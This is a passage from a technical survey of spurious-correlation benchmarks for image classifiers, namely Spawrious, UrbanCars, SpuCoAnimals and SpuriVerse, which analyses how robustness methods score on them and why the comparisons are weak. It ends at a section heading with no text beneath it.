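The breeds swap backgrounds between environments, so every picture on dirt shows a bulldog in the first environment and a dachshund in the second. Comparing the environments shows that dirt does not reliably indicate either breed. ERM does not need this comparison because it pools the data, and dirt appears equally often with both breeds in the pool. The harmful link is between the pair of backgrounds (dirt and jungle) and the pair of breeds (bulldog and dachshund), and it is perfect in both environments.

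IRM looks for a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. A representation that records the set of backgrounds and which breed in each pair the dog more closely resembles meets this condition, because it allows the same error-free classifier in both environments. IRM therefore does not rule out the pair-then-breed rule. GroupDRO, with environments as its groups, has no worst group to improve, because the rule's error is zero in both.

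The alignment methods are harder to dismiss. CORAL penalises differences in the averages and covariances of a network's features, and the environments do differ in how breeds and single backgrounds go together. Take one feature that is 1 for bulldogs and another that is 1 for pictures on dirt. If the breeds swap, the covariance of the two features is

0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875 in the first environment

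0 − 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625 in the second

The difference of 0.25 appears in two entries of the covariance matrix, so it adds 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 to the squared distance, compared with 0.017 from the beach feature in the one-to-one data. The signal is stronger still if both breeds share a background, as in the paper's version of Hard. Half of all dogs are then on the beach in the first environment and none in the second, so that feature's average and variance alone add 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.31.

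CORAL thus penalizes features that record single landscapes. It does not penalize a feature that is 1 for both dirt and jungle, since this feature has the same average and the same covariance with every breed in both environments. But a network might have to build this feature by adding separate dirt and jungle features, and the sum would be weaker if CORAL had weakened those. This benefit would be indirect, and the theory doesn't guarantee it.

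### The measured scores

Lynch and colleagues obtained these accuracies on the many-to-many tests:

| Method | ResNet-18, Easy | ResNet-18, Medium | ResNet-18, Hard | ResNet-50, Easy | ResNet-50, Medium | ResNet-50, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| GroupDRO | 74.8% | 52.1% | 52.8% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| IRM | 73.3% | 42.4% | 44.5% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% |
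| CORAL | 79.9% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 81.2% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| MMD-AAE | 83.5% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 80.6% | 59.4% | 54.4% |

A network that consistently followed the pair-then-breed rule would score zero, so none of the networks does. The lowest score, 42.4%, is well above the 25% expected from guessing. Training did not require the networks to distinguish bulldogs from labradors, so some of this ability probably comes from pretraining. Lynch and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with ERM, and it scored 71.5%, 43.2% and 45.0%, below the ResNet-18 on all three.

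The IRM results are consistent with the derivation that IRM gets no useful information from comparing environments. On Medium, IRM scores 9 points below ERM with the smaller network and 15 points above it with the larger one, where it has the best score of any algorithm. A real advantage should not depend so much on the network. The error margins for IRM on Medium are probably 7 and 4 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the swing.

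CORAL does better than the derivation alone would suggest. It beats ERM by 7 to 12 points in five of the six comparisons and loses by 2.5 points in the sixth, Easy with ResNet-50. Suppressing single-landscape features could explain these gains, but so could a general regularising effect. If the signal from the environments were the main cause, the gains should be bigger here than in the one-to-one challenges, where that signal is much weaker. The average gain is instead about the same with ResNet-18 (7.9 points here, 7.4 in one-to-one) and smaller with ResNet-50 (6.3 here, 8.3 in one-to-one). Shuffling the pictures between the two environments before training would help decide between the explanations. The penalty would remain, but the environments would no longer differ systematically, so any gain that persisted would have to come from something other than that difference.

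An analysis of the errors could test whether networks use the background to choose the pair. If they followed the pair-then-breed rule, every error would be a breed from the other pair. If they ignored the background and confused all breeds equally often, two-thirds of the errors would still be from that pair, because it contains two of the three wrong breeds. The misclassified bulldog in the snow is therefore only weak evidence that networks use the background this way. The one-to-one tests separate the two cases more clearly, because only a third of the errors would match the background by chance.

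### Why the scores do not isolate cue sharing

Lynch and colleagues describe the many-to-many splits as often significantly more challenging than the one-to-one splits. For ERM, the differences vary widely:

| Network | Easy, one-to-one → many-to-many | Medium, one-to-one → many-to-many | Hard, one-to-one → many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.15% → 72.51% | 69.85% → 51.36% | 65.65% → 47.02% |
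| ResNet-50 | 77.49% → 83.80% | 76.60% → 53.05% | 71.32% → 58.70% |

With ResNet-50, accuracy drops by almost 24 points on Medium but rises by 6 on Easy. The rise on Easy suggests that shared cues are not harder in general. The two designs also differ in several ways besides cue sharing, and any of these could affect the scores.

The one-to-one and many-to-many data differ in how strongly breed and background are linked. In the pooled one-to-one data, the correlation between a breed and its own background is 0.95. In the many-to-many data, it is 0.33 between a single breed and a single background, but exactly 1 between a pair of breeds and their shared set of backgrounds. Only the one-to-one data include a neutral background. The many-to-many classifiers also train on each breed against two backgrounds equally often, so the scenery for each breed is more varied, and their tests use two backgrounds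 per breed instead of one.

The difficulty labels aren't comparable between the one-to-one and many-to-many splits either. Lynch and colleagues chose the many-to-many splits much as they had chosen the one-to-one splits, except that the one from their early experiments became Hard instead of Easy. They again set the levels by how well ERM did, so "Medium" only ranks a split against others of the same design. Even that ranking is unreliable, since ERM with ResNet-50 scores lower on many-to-many Medium than on Hard. With bulldogs and dachshunds as one pair, as in all three released splits, there are 15 × 6 = 90 ways to give each pair its two backgrounds. Three of these, chosen partly for their difficulty, are weak evidence about the average split.

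Tuning also complicates the comparison between one-to-one and many-to-many scores. Lynch and colleagues tuned the one-to-one settings on Easy and the many-to-many settings on Hard, then reused each for the other two splits. Both Medium scores therefore come from reused settings, while in the Easy and Hard comparisons only one of the two scores comes from settings tuned on that split.

### A controlled comparison

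A fairer experiment would keep the breeds, backgrounds, number of pictures, networks and tuning budget the same, and change only how the training set pairs breeds with backgrounds. Both designs could share one test set, with bulldogs and dachshunds in the snow and on the beach, and labradors and corgis on dirt and in the jungle. In the one-to-one version, the training set would pair bulldogs with dirt, dachshunds with jungle, labradors with snow and corgis with the beach. Every test background would then point to a wrong breed under both designs. The desert could be the neutral background for all four breeds.

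It is impossible to match the designs in every way at once. With the same number of neutral pictures, the one-to-one cue carries twice as much information. Three training sets would deal with this:

| Training set | Pictures on misleading backgrounds | Neutral pictures | Cue-only accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, same neutral share | 80% | 20% | 85% | 1.6 bits |
| One-to-one, same information | 40% | 60% | 55% | 0.8 bits |
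| Many-to-many | 80%, half on each of two backgrounds | 20% | 45% | 0.8 bits |

If many-to-many accuracy were lower than both one-to-one scores, sharing cues between classes would probably be a cause. A score between the two could be due to the strength of the cue or the number of neutral pictures. The experimenters should repeat all three designs with many random assignments of backgrounds, fixed before anyone sees how ERM performs, and with enough training runs per assignment to distinguish a difference between designs from chance variation between runs.

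### Can one-to-one links describe the structure?

Lynch and colleagues write that many-to-many correlations are not an aggregation of one-to-one correlations and "cannot be expressed or decomposed in the form of the latter". Their own formal definition makes this hard to maintain. Merge bulldogs and dachshunds into one class, labradors and corgis into another, and the backgrounds into two sets:

| | Dirt or jungle | Snow or beach |
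|---|---|---|
| Bulldog or dachshund | 12,672 | 0 |
| Labrador or corgi | 0 | 12,672 |

The merged table is one-to-one, with two classes, two cues and no counterexamples. Its correlation is 1 in training and −1 in the test, which meets the one-to-one condition. The cue gives 1 bit of information about the merged class, the same amount it gives about the breed, so the merged table contains all of the information in the many-to-many link. Within a pair, breed and background are independent in the pooled data.

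The four-breed data even satisfy the one-to-one condition without any merging. A quarter of the pictures show bulldogs, a quarter have a dirt background and an eighth have both, so the correlation between the two is

(1/8 − 1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3

In the test set, no bulldog appears on dirt, and the correlation between the two is −1/3. The same holds for dachshunds and jungle, labradors and snow, and corgis and the beach. This is enough to meet the one-to-one condition, which allows a background to go with a second breed as well. When the breeds swap backgrounds between environments, each environment on its own is a perfect one-to-one dataset, so the pooled data are an aggregation of two one-to-one datasets.

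A narrower version of the claim holds. No single matching of four breeds to four backgrounds describes the pooled data, because any such matching covers only half of the pictures. If the breeds were merged into two classes, a classifier could reach zero training error using the background alone. With four classes, the background only narrows the choice to two breeds, so the classifier also needs features of the dog in every picture. The novelty is thus a one-to-one link between groups of breeds and groups of backgrounds, combined with a finer classification task that the link cannot solve.

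### Later results on both designs

Mitchell and colleagues tested a method they call unlearning from experience, or ULE. They train two networks side by side on the same pictures. The first, which they call the student, trains normally and is free to pick up cues. The second, the teacher, minimises

λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × ‖N(−g_s) − N(g_t)‖²

where g_s and g_t record how strongly each part of the input (or of an internal layer) affects the predictions of the student and the teacher, N scales them to a common size, and λ sets the balance. The second term pushes the teacher to rely on whatever the student ignores. This makes sense only if cues are easier to learn than core features, an assumption that Mitchell and colleagues state openly. In their main experiments they train only the last layer, and they choose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they still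 need some cue labels.

ULE's average accuracy with ResNet-50 was 92.0%, 75.4% and 76.8% on the one-to-one tests and 90.6%, 82.4% and 80.4% on the many-to-many tests. Its many-to-many scores were the best in the comparison. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and blends their labels to match, was next best with 89.6%, 77.2% and 71.2%. The class-by-cue table does not easily explain Mixup's success, because a blend of a bulldog on dirt and a labrador in the snow carries part of both labels and is not a true counterexample.

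The worst-group scores reverse the usual order of the two designs:

| Method and network | One-to-one, Easy | One-to-one, Medium | One-to-one, Hard | Many-to-many, Easy | Many-to-many, Medium | Many-to-many, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-18 | 66.2% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 73.8% | 58.9% | 54.9% |
| ULE, ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 61.4% | 56.3% | 82.8% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| ULE, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 54.5% | 66.4% | 87.7% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
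| ULE, ViT-H-14 | 90.6% | 89.3% | 85.6% | 94.6% | 88.9% | 90.0% |

In 11 of these 12 comparisons, the many-to-many score is higher than the one-to-one score with the same label. Even ERM's worst-group accuracy on the many-to-many tests is higher than the average accuracy Lynch and colleagues found with the same kind of network. This may be because freezing the earlier layers prevents the network from learning new background features, but the selection of settings also differs. The last row uses a large vision transformer with frozen pretrained weights, and its high scores show that the starting network can matter more than the robustness algorithm.

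*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports the opposite order for GroupDRO, which does worse on the many-to-many tests than on the one-to-one tests. Its worst-group accuracy falls from 91.9% to 77.6% on Easy, from 54.9% to 47.3% on Medium and from 80.1% to 47.1% on Hard. Its average accuracy falls from 95.1% to 92.2% on Easy, from 86.9% to 79.0% on Medium and from 90.5% to 71.5% on Hard. All six averages are at least 10 points higher than those Lynch and colleagues measured for GroupDRO in 2023.

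Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, ran new baselines on one challenge of each design, again with a ResNet-50:

| Method | One-to-one Easy, average | One-to-one Easy, worst group | Many-to-many Hard, average | Many-to-many Hard, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.0% | 84.1% | 77.4% | 54.9% |
| IRM | 93.0% | 86.2% | 64.7% | 35.2% |
| CORAL | 93.1% | 86.4% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
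| MMD | 93.1% | 86.2% | 76.6% | 54.4% |

ERM now scores almost 19 points higher on many-to-many Hard than it did in 2023, a larger change than any algorithm produced in the original experiments. CORAL's 9-point lead has disappeared. This is consistent with the derivation that aligning the environments need not remove the harmful link, and it makes it less likely that the environments alone explain the 2023 gains. On one-to-one Easy, CORAL's lead shrinks from 12 points to 2. Medina and colleagues started from the second version of the standard ImageNet weights, which may explain part of ERM's improvement.

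Their own method, eX2L, trains a second classifier to recognise the background. For each picture, it computes one heat map of the regions that matter for the breed and another for the background, and penalises overlap between them. This penalty discourages the breed classifier from relying on the background, which neither the class labels nor the environments do. eX2L reached an average accuracy of 82.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 66.3% on many-to-many Hard.

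Medina and colleagues say that sampling all groups equally is critical for their method, but the occupied many-to-many groups are already the same size, so the gain there must come from something else, presumably the overlap penalty. They also claim the best results so far, but ULE had already reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.6% with the same network and the same version of the starting weights. The uncertainty in eX2L's worst-group score is almost 9 points, so the two methods may be equally good.

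Bigger networks do not always score higher. *A²* (2026) fits a linear classifier to features from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. With centre crops, the small version (21 million parameters) scored 80.2% on one-to-one Hard and 68.4% on many-to-many Hard, while the giant version (1.1 billion parameters) scored 72.6% and 61.4%. The choice of crop mattered even more. With random crops, the small version scored 38.2% and 22.1%, the latter below chance. A random crop can miss much of the dog and leave mostly scenery, which would explain a score this low.

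Comparing scores across these papers is risky even when the challenge has the same name. Mitchell and colleagues state that they copied rival methods' scores from Lynch and colleagues, but they give 66.9% for MMD-AAE on many-to-many Hard, where the table above has 54.4%. Perhaps they used another version of the results. The 12.5-point gap is larger than most of the improvements these papers report.

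### Cues linked to one class or to several

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) drew a similar distinction earlier, in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*. They studied naturally occurring cues in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They call a spurious correlation class-specific if the cue appears with one class significantly more than with the others, as the sea does with ships, and weak if the cue appears with several classes. A plain white background, for example, is common in pictures of cars, ships, birds and deer.

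Şimşek and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and gave each test picture a confusion score. The score is the entropy of the networks' average class probabilities, averaged over the course of training. A low score means that the networks confidently predicted the same class. Among the low-scoring pictures that the networks got wrong, they found class-specific cues, such as the sea in a picture of a plane that the networks classified as a ship. Weak cues were more common among high-scoring pictures, for which the networks tended to predict different classes.

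They argue from this that ensembling, which combines the predictions of several networks, helps with weak cues in particular. In an invented example, ten networks classify an image of a bulldog in the snow, and four get it right. If snow appeared only with corgis in training, the other six might all predict "corgi" and outvote them. If snow appeared with both labradors and corgis, the six might split evenly, and "bulldog" would win with four votes to three for each of the other labels.

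The evidence from CIFAR-10 comes from sorting and inspecting pictures, and Şimşek and colleagues present the point about ensembles as part of a hypothesis. That point may not carry over to Spawrious. "Weak" refers to the number of classes a cue goes with, and in the many-to-many data the background still rules out the correct breed in every test picture. The wrong answers may also not split evenly between two breeds. A network that follows the pair-then-breed rule chooses between labrador and corgi by the dog's appearance, so if bulldogs look more like labradors, most of the networks will make the same mistake. Training ensembles on both halves of Spawrious, with the training tables matched as above, would show whether voting corrects more of the errors a cue causes when classes share that cue.

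## UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals: several cues in one benchmark

The benchmarks described so far score classifiers on one labelled cue per picture, but real photographs often contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to test what happens when an algorithm corrects for only one of them. In a presentation of the paper, they cite ImageNet's volleyball class, where both the background and other objects can indicate the class. SpuCoAnimals also has more than one cue, but spreads them across different classes.

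### The three-way table of UrbanCars

The task in UrbanCars is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as vans and pickup trucks. Li and colleagues cut the cars out of photographs and pasted each one at the centre of an urban scene (an alley, a crosswalk) or a country scene (a forest road, a field road). They then pasted a second object to the right of the car, either urban (a fireplug, a stop sign) or country (a cow, a horse).

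Each cue matches the class in 95% of the training pictures. Within a class the two cues vary independently, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 4.75% + 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives 4,000 training pictures per class, which makes:

| | Urban background, urban object | Urban background, country object | Country background, urban object | Country background, country object |
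|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban car | 3,610 | 190 | 190 | 10 |
| Country car | 10 | 190 | 190 | 3,610 |

Tables of class against background and class against object would each show only a 3,800/200 split, and different designs could produce the same two tables. If the same 200 pictures in each class had both the uncommon background and the uncommon object, background and object would always agree, and no training picture could show which of them a classifier was using.

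The background alone predicts the class with 95% accuracy, and so does the object alone. Using both cues is no more accurate, because the two classes are equally likely when the cues disagree. Mutual information with the class still rises, from 0.71 bits for one cue to 0.88 bits for both, because when the cues agree, the class they indicate is correct 99.7% of the time.

### Measuring each cue separately

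Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the pictures where both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore start from the in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups as in the training set, and report how far accuracy falls below it in three cases:

- The background gap covers pictures where only the background is uncommon for the class.
- The object gap covers pictures where only the object is uncommon.
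- The combined gap covers pictures where both are uncommon.

ERM has an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%, a background gap of −15.3 points, an object gap of −11.2 and a combined gap of −69.2. When both cues mislead, its accuracy is only 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When only one cue misleads, the other largely compensates, so a test that changed only the background would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

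The gaps are averages over six training runs, but the test set is small. The supplement lists 500 pictures, and *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* lists 1,000. Each gap depends on a quarter of them, so classifying one picture differently changes the gap by 0.4 to 0.8 points in a single run.

### Labels for one cue or both

Li and colleagues tested four methods that use cue labels. Three are familiar from Waterbirds: GroupDRO, subsampling every group to the size of the smallest, and last-layer retraining. The fourth, domain-independent training, fits a separate classifier for each cue value on top of shared features.

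| Method | Cue labels used | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
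| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

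With labels for both cues, every method shrinks all three gaps but loses some accuracy. Subsampling loses the most because the smallest group has ten pictures, which leaves about 80 of the 8,000 for training. Last-layer retraining used the same small subset here, which may explain its large combined gap.

When given labels for one cue, all four methods shrink the gap for that cue and widen the gap for the other. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. The training table suggests why. Giving the four combinations of class and background equal weight makes the background uninformative, as on Waterbirds, but the object still matches the class 95% of the time. A benchmark with only the background cue would have shown GroupDRO's improvement from −15.3 to −4.2 but not the wider gap for the object.

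However, the object gap can widen even when a classifier relies on the object no more than before. The gap is measured on pictures where the object misleads and the background helps, so a classifier that stops using the background gets more of them wrong. The scores for domain-independent training with background labels are consistent with this, because its object gap (−27.0) and combined gap (−25.2) are nearly equal.

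A fairer measure is the cost of an uncommon object averaged over common and uncommon backgrounds, which can be derived from the published scores. ERM's accuracy when both cues are common works out at 99.2%. An uncommon object lowers it by 13 points on a common background and by 54 on an uncommon one, or 33 on average. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Method | Cost of an uncommon object, after training with background labels | Cost of an uncommon background, after training with object labels |
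|---|---|---|
| ERM (no labels in training) | 33 points | 37 points |
| GroupDRO | 40 | 44 |
| Domain-independent | 28 | 38 |
| Subsampling | 38 | 64 |
| Last-layer retraining | 32 | 39 |

By this measure, subsampling with object labels greatly increases reliance on the background, and GroupDRO increases reliance on the unlabelled cue by about seven points. The other methods show little or no increase. The measure is rough, because accuracies near 100% can hide a change in what a classifier uses. Even so, a model that has passed a test for one cue may make more mistakes than before when another cue is misleading.

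### Methods without cue labels

Some methods try to find the counterexamples without cue labels in training. Just Train Twice, for instance, relies on the mistakes of a first network. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses a briefly trained network to divide the data into groups, then applies GroupDRO to them. Li and colleagues found that the results depend on how long the first network trains:

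| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Just Train Twice, after one pass through the data | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, after one pass | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, after two passes | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

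After one pass, ERM's predictions on balanced validation pictures matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore reflect mainly the background after one pass, but the object has more influence after the second. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* describes an attempt to catch both cues by training two deliberately biased networks, but all three gaps were slightly worse than ERM's.

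CutMix, a general-purpose method that pastes patches of one training picture into another, nearly tripled the background gap. It was not designed to remove cues, but people who use it to raise accuracy could widen the gap without noticing.

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which creates extra training pictures by giving cars a background or an object from the other class. It trains one last layer on the original pictures and one on each kind of altered picture, and another classifier sets the weight of each layer for a new picture. The method needs no cue labels, but its users must know what the cues are, and on UrbanCars it also uses outlines of the car and the object. It has an unusual advantage here because its altered pictures closely resemble the rare groups in the test.

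### How much better tuning helps

Li and colleagues kept the penalty on large parameters at its usual 0.0001, although GroupDRO had needed a much stronger one on Waterbirds. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method on UrbanCars and raised worst-group accuracy by 23 points on average. The best penalty for GroupDRO was 1.0, ten thousand times the value Li and colleagues used.

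ERM then reached 56.8% on its worst group, Just Train Twice 68.3% and EIIL 78.9%. SPARE, which clusters a network's outputs early in training and balances the clusters, reached 80.5%. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), which introduced SPARE, singles out UrbanCars as the benchmark where SPARE does especially well. The methods with group labels scored between 78.9% and 84.3%. Last-layer retraining scored 81.9%, this time using the validation pictures.

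SPARE's average accuracy was 90.3%, so none of its eight groups was more than about ten points below that. An algorithm can therefore correct for both cues without cue labels in training, at least if its settings are chosen using validation pictures labelled for both cues. The retuned experiments do not cover the case where only one cue has labels, which is where the evidence of a trade-off is strongest.

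### SpuCoAnimals as two tables side by side

*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCo, a Python package that implements the main robustness algorithms in a common framework, and SpuCoAnimals, a dataset of unaltered ImageNet photographs in four classes. CLIP sorted the photographs by background.

| | Land | Water | Indoor | Outdoor |
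|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird | 500 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Small dog | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Big dog | 0 | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |

The top left and bottom right quarters each look like a Waterbirds table with equally common classes. Cue-only accuracy is 40,000/42,000, or 95.2%, and the mutual information is 1.72 bits. One bit comes from separating birds from dogs, and the remaining 0.72 from separating the two classes within each pair.

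SpuCoAnimals does not meet the many-to-many condition, because the backgrounds do not swap between birds and dogs at test time. The test set has 500 pictures for each of the same eight groups, so birds keep their land and water backgrounds and dogs keep theirs. The test therefore penalises a classifier for using the background to tell landbirds from waterbirds, or small dogs from big ones, but not for using it to tell birds from dogs. Spawrious many-to-many instead penalises using the background to tell one group of classes from another.

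The backgrounds of the two halves overlap more in the photographs than in the table. CLIP labeled the backgrounds using separate word lists for birds and dogs, but "grass" was on both, under "land" for birds and "outdoor" for dogs. About 42% of the grass pictures show landbirds and 52% show big dogs. If grass counts as one cue across both halves, cue-only accuracy falls to 77.5%.

The dog classes are also poorly sorted by size. The "big" dogs include pugs and French bulldogs, and the "small" ones include Ibizan hounds, so a classifier cannot rely on size and has to learn which breeds belong to each class.

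### Results on SpuCoAnimals

Joshi and colleagues first trained small networks from scratch. A later version of their paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, used a larger network pretrained with CLIP, trained only its last layer, and tuned each method the same way as on UrbanCars.

| Method | From scratch, worst group | From scratch, average | CLIP, worst group | CLIP, average |
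|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 75.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 11.8% | 60.6% | 57.4% | 83.6% |
| EIIL | 12.9% | 69.4% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| SPARE | 31.2% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 76.5% |
| GroupDRO | 36.7% | 50.7% | 67.1% | 75.1% |
| Group balancing | 41.1% | 49.9% | 69.9% | 79.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 42.6% | 69.0% | 66.5% | 80.0% |

With CLIP features, every method beats tuned ERM on the worst group by at least 18 points, a larger margin than most had on Waterbirds in the same experiments. The best score is 70.1%, from a method that starts with a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

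Without pretraining, Just Train Twice and EIIL score below the 25% expected from guessing. Group balancing, which draws equally many pictures from each group, raises worst-group accuracy by 32 points but lowers average accuracy by 35. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it does better than GroupDRO because, although both methods show the network the rare pictures so often that the training loss on them becomes low, GroupDRO then shifts weight back to the large groups, where the background reliably predicts the class.

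When trained from scratch, ERM's accuracy also differs between groups of the same size. It classified 33.2% of landbirds on water correctly, but 12.5% of waterbirds on land, 10.2% of big dogs indoors and 8.3% of small dogs outdoors. These four groups are equivalent in the class-by-cue table, so the differences must come from how easy the animals and backgrounds are to learn. A benchmark with a single pair of classes could not show how one algorithm performs on birds and dogs together.

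Tuning is harder here than on Waterbirds because the validation set is as skewed as the training set. Each rare group has only 25 validation pictures, so one mistake changes that group's accuracy by four points. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) added a new method to group balancing and raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 42.0%, a difference well within the noise.

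### More groups and more varied cues

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* concludes that robustness algorithms perform worse as the number of groups grows. Averaged over the eight methods other than ERM, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 3 points on CelebA and 7 on Waterbirds, which have four groups each. It is 13 points on both UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals, which have eight groups each, and 15 on SpuCoSun, which has sixteen. The datasets also differ in their images, classes and the networks used, and the paper acknowledges that a controlled comparison is impossible.

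In SpuCoSun, the classes are four kinds of scene, and the cue is an object pasted over the centre of the picture. The best methods reach 68% to 70% accuracy on the worst group. With a blank patch over the centre instead, so that there was no cue to use, ERM reached only 71.3%. Most of the remaining errors may therefore occur because part of the scene is hidden, not because the model relies on the cue.

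The effect of variety is easier to isolate, because two versions of SpuCoSun differ only in the pasted object. One version pairs each class with a single kind of object, such as golf balls. The other pairs each class with three kinds, such as golf balls, tennis balls and basketballs, and networks learn this cue more slowly. The extra variety lowered the score of Just Train Twice from 63.5% to 55.8% and that of SPARE from 66.3% to 62.2%. Both methods assume that a network learns the cue first. EIIL and most methods that use group labels did not get worse.

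### Cues that nobody chose

UrbanCars uses two known cues that are, by design, equally reliable and independent of each other within each class. Real cues may be unknown, differ in reliability and be linked to each other, so the size of the trade-off in UrbanCars is a poor guide to its size elsewhere. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* criticizes earlier methods for either assuming a known list of cues or relying on interpretability tools to find them, and proposes a method that first identifies the relevant cues.

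Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had planted, a watermark in Chinese characters on many training pictures in the "carton" class. When they added a similar watermark to every validation picture, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They also looked for a trade-off between the watermark and other cues. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but adding the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 without that training. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference amounts to three pictures, and the evidence for a trade-off is much weaker here than on UrbanCars.

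Medical images can contain many more cues. *Discover and Cure* (2023) lists seven in photographs of skin lesions, including hair, rulers, ink markings and dark corners. With two diagnoses and each cue either present or absent, a full table would have 2 × 2⁷ = 256 cells. Many would probably be empty, and labelling every cue would be expensive.

Having several cues in a dataset is also not enough to test for a trade-off. *Discover and Cure* describes a task built from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by context. In the training pictures, cats are on sofas or beds and dogs are with benches or bikes. In the test pictures, both animals are with shelves. Each picture has only one labelled cue, and the test cue is new, so we can't tell from the scores whether a method that suppresses sofas makes a classifier rely more on something else. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement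 for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* still used MetaShift in 2025, alongside Waterbirds and Spawrious. None of these three datasets labels two cues in the same picture.

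## SpuriVerse and the testing of large pretrained models

Lynch and colleagues built the training set of Spawrious, so they could count the bulldogs in the desert. UrbanCars allows the same kind of count for two cues at once. A tester cannot fill in such a class-by-cue table for a large vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures. The model learns from web-scale data without a fixed list of classes, and labelling every possible cue in those data would be impractical. One alternative is to start from the model's mistakes, guess which feature misled it, and test the guess by changing that feature.

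### From GPT-4o's errors to 124 cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, did this with multiple-choice questions about pictures. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 questions from four existing collections and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o whether a cue could explain each error, and which one. This left 1,717 questions. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them and corrected the suggested cue where necessary.
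3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without it.
4. Stable Diffusion drew ten pictures of each scene, and people checked that they matched the descriptions.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 pictures. A question stayed in the benchmark if at least one of these models was 30 or more percentage points more accurate without the cue.

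In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that the weather is rainy. If the umbrella causes the error, the model should do better on sunny pictures without one. Of the 194 questions, 124 passed this test. Each of these comes with its original picture and the ten synthetic pictures that contain the cue, for 1,364 questions in total.

The human review in step 2 matters more than GPT-4o's output because the prompt stated that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation" and asked for the two most likely features. This wording biases GPT-4o toward naming a cue even when a spurious correlation didn't cause the error.

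The 124 cues are also of several kinds. About a third are objects that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. Slightly more are cases of "visual predominance", where the model answers about the most striking object in the picture instead of the one in question. Another category covers resemblance, such as a mannequin that the model mistakes for a real person. A model could make that mistake without any misleading link in its training data. Even for the umbrella, the test shows that the object changes the model's answer, but not how often umbrellas and rain appeared together in the training data.

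### Scores of the 15 models

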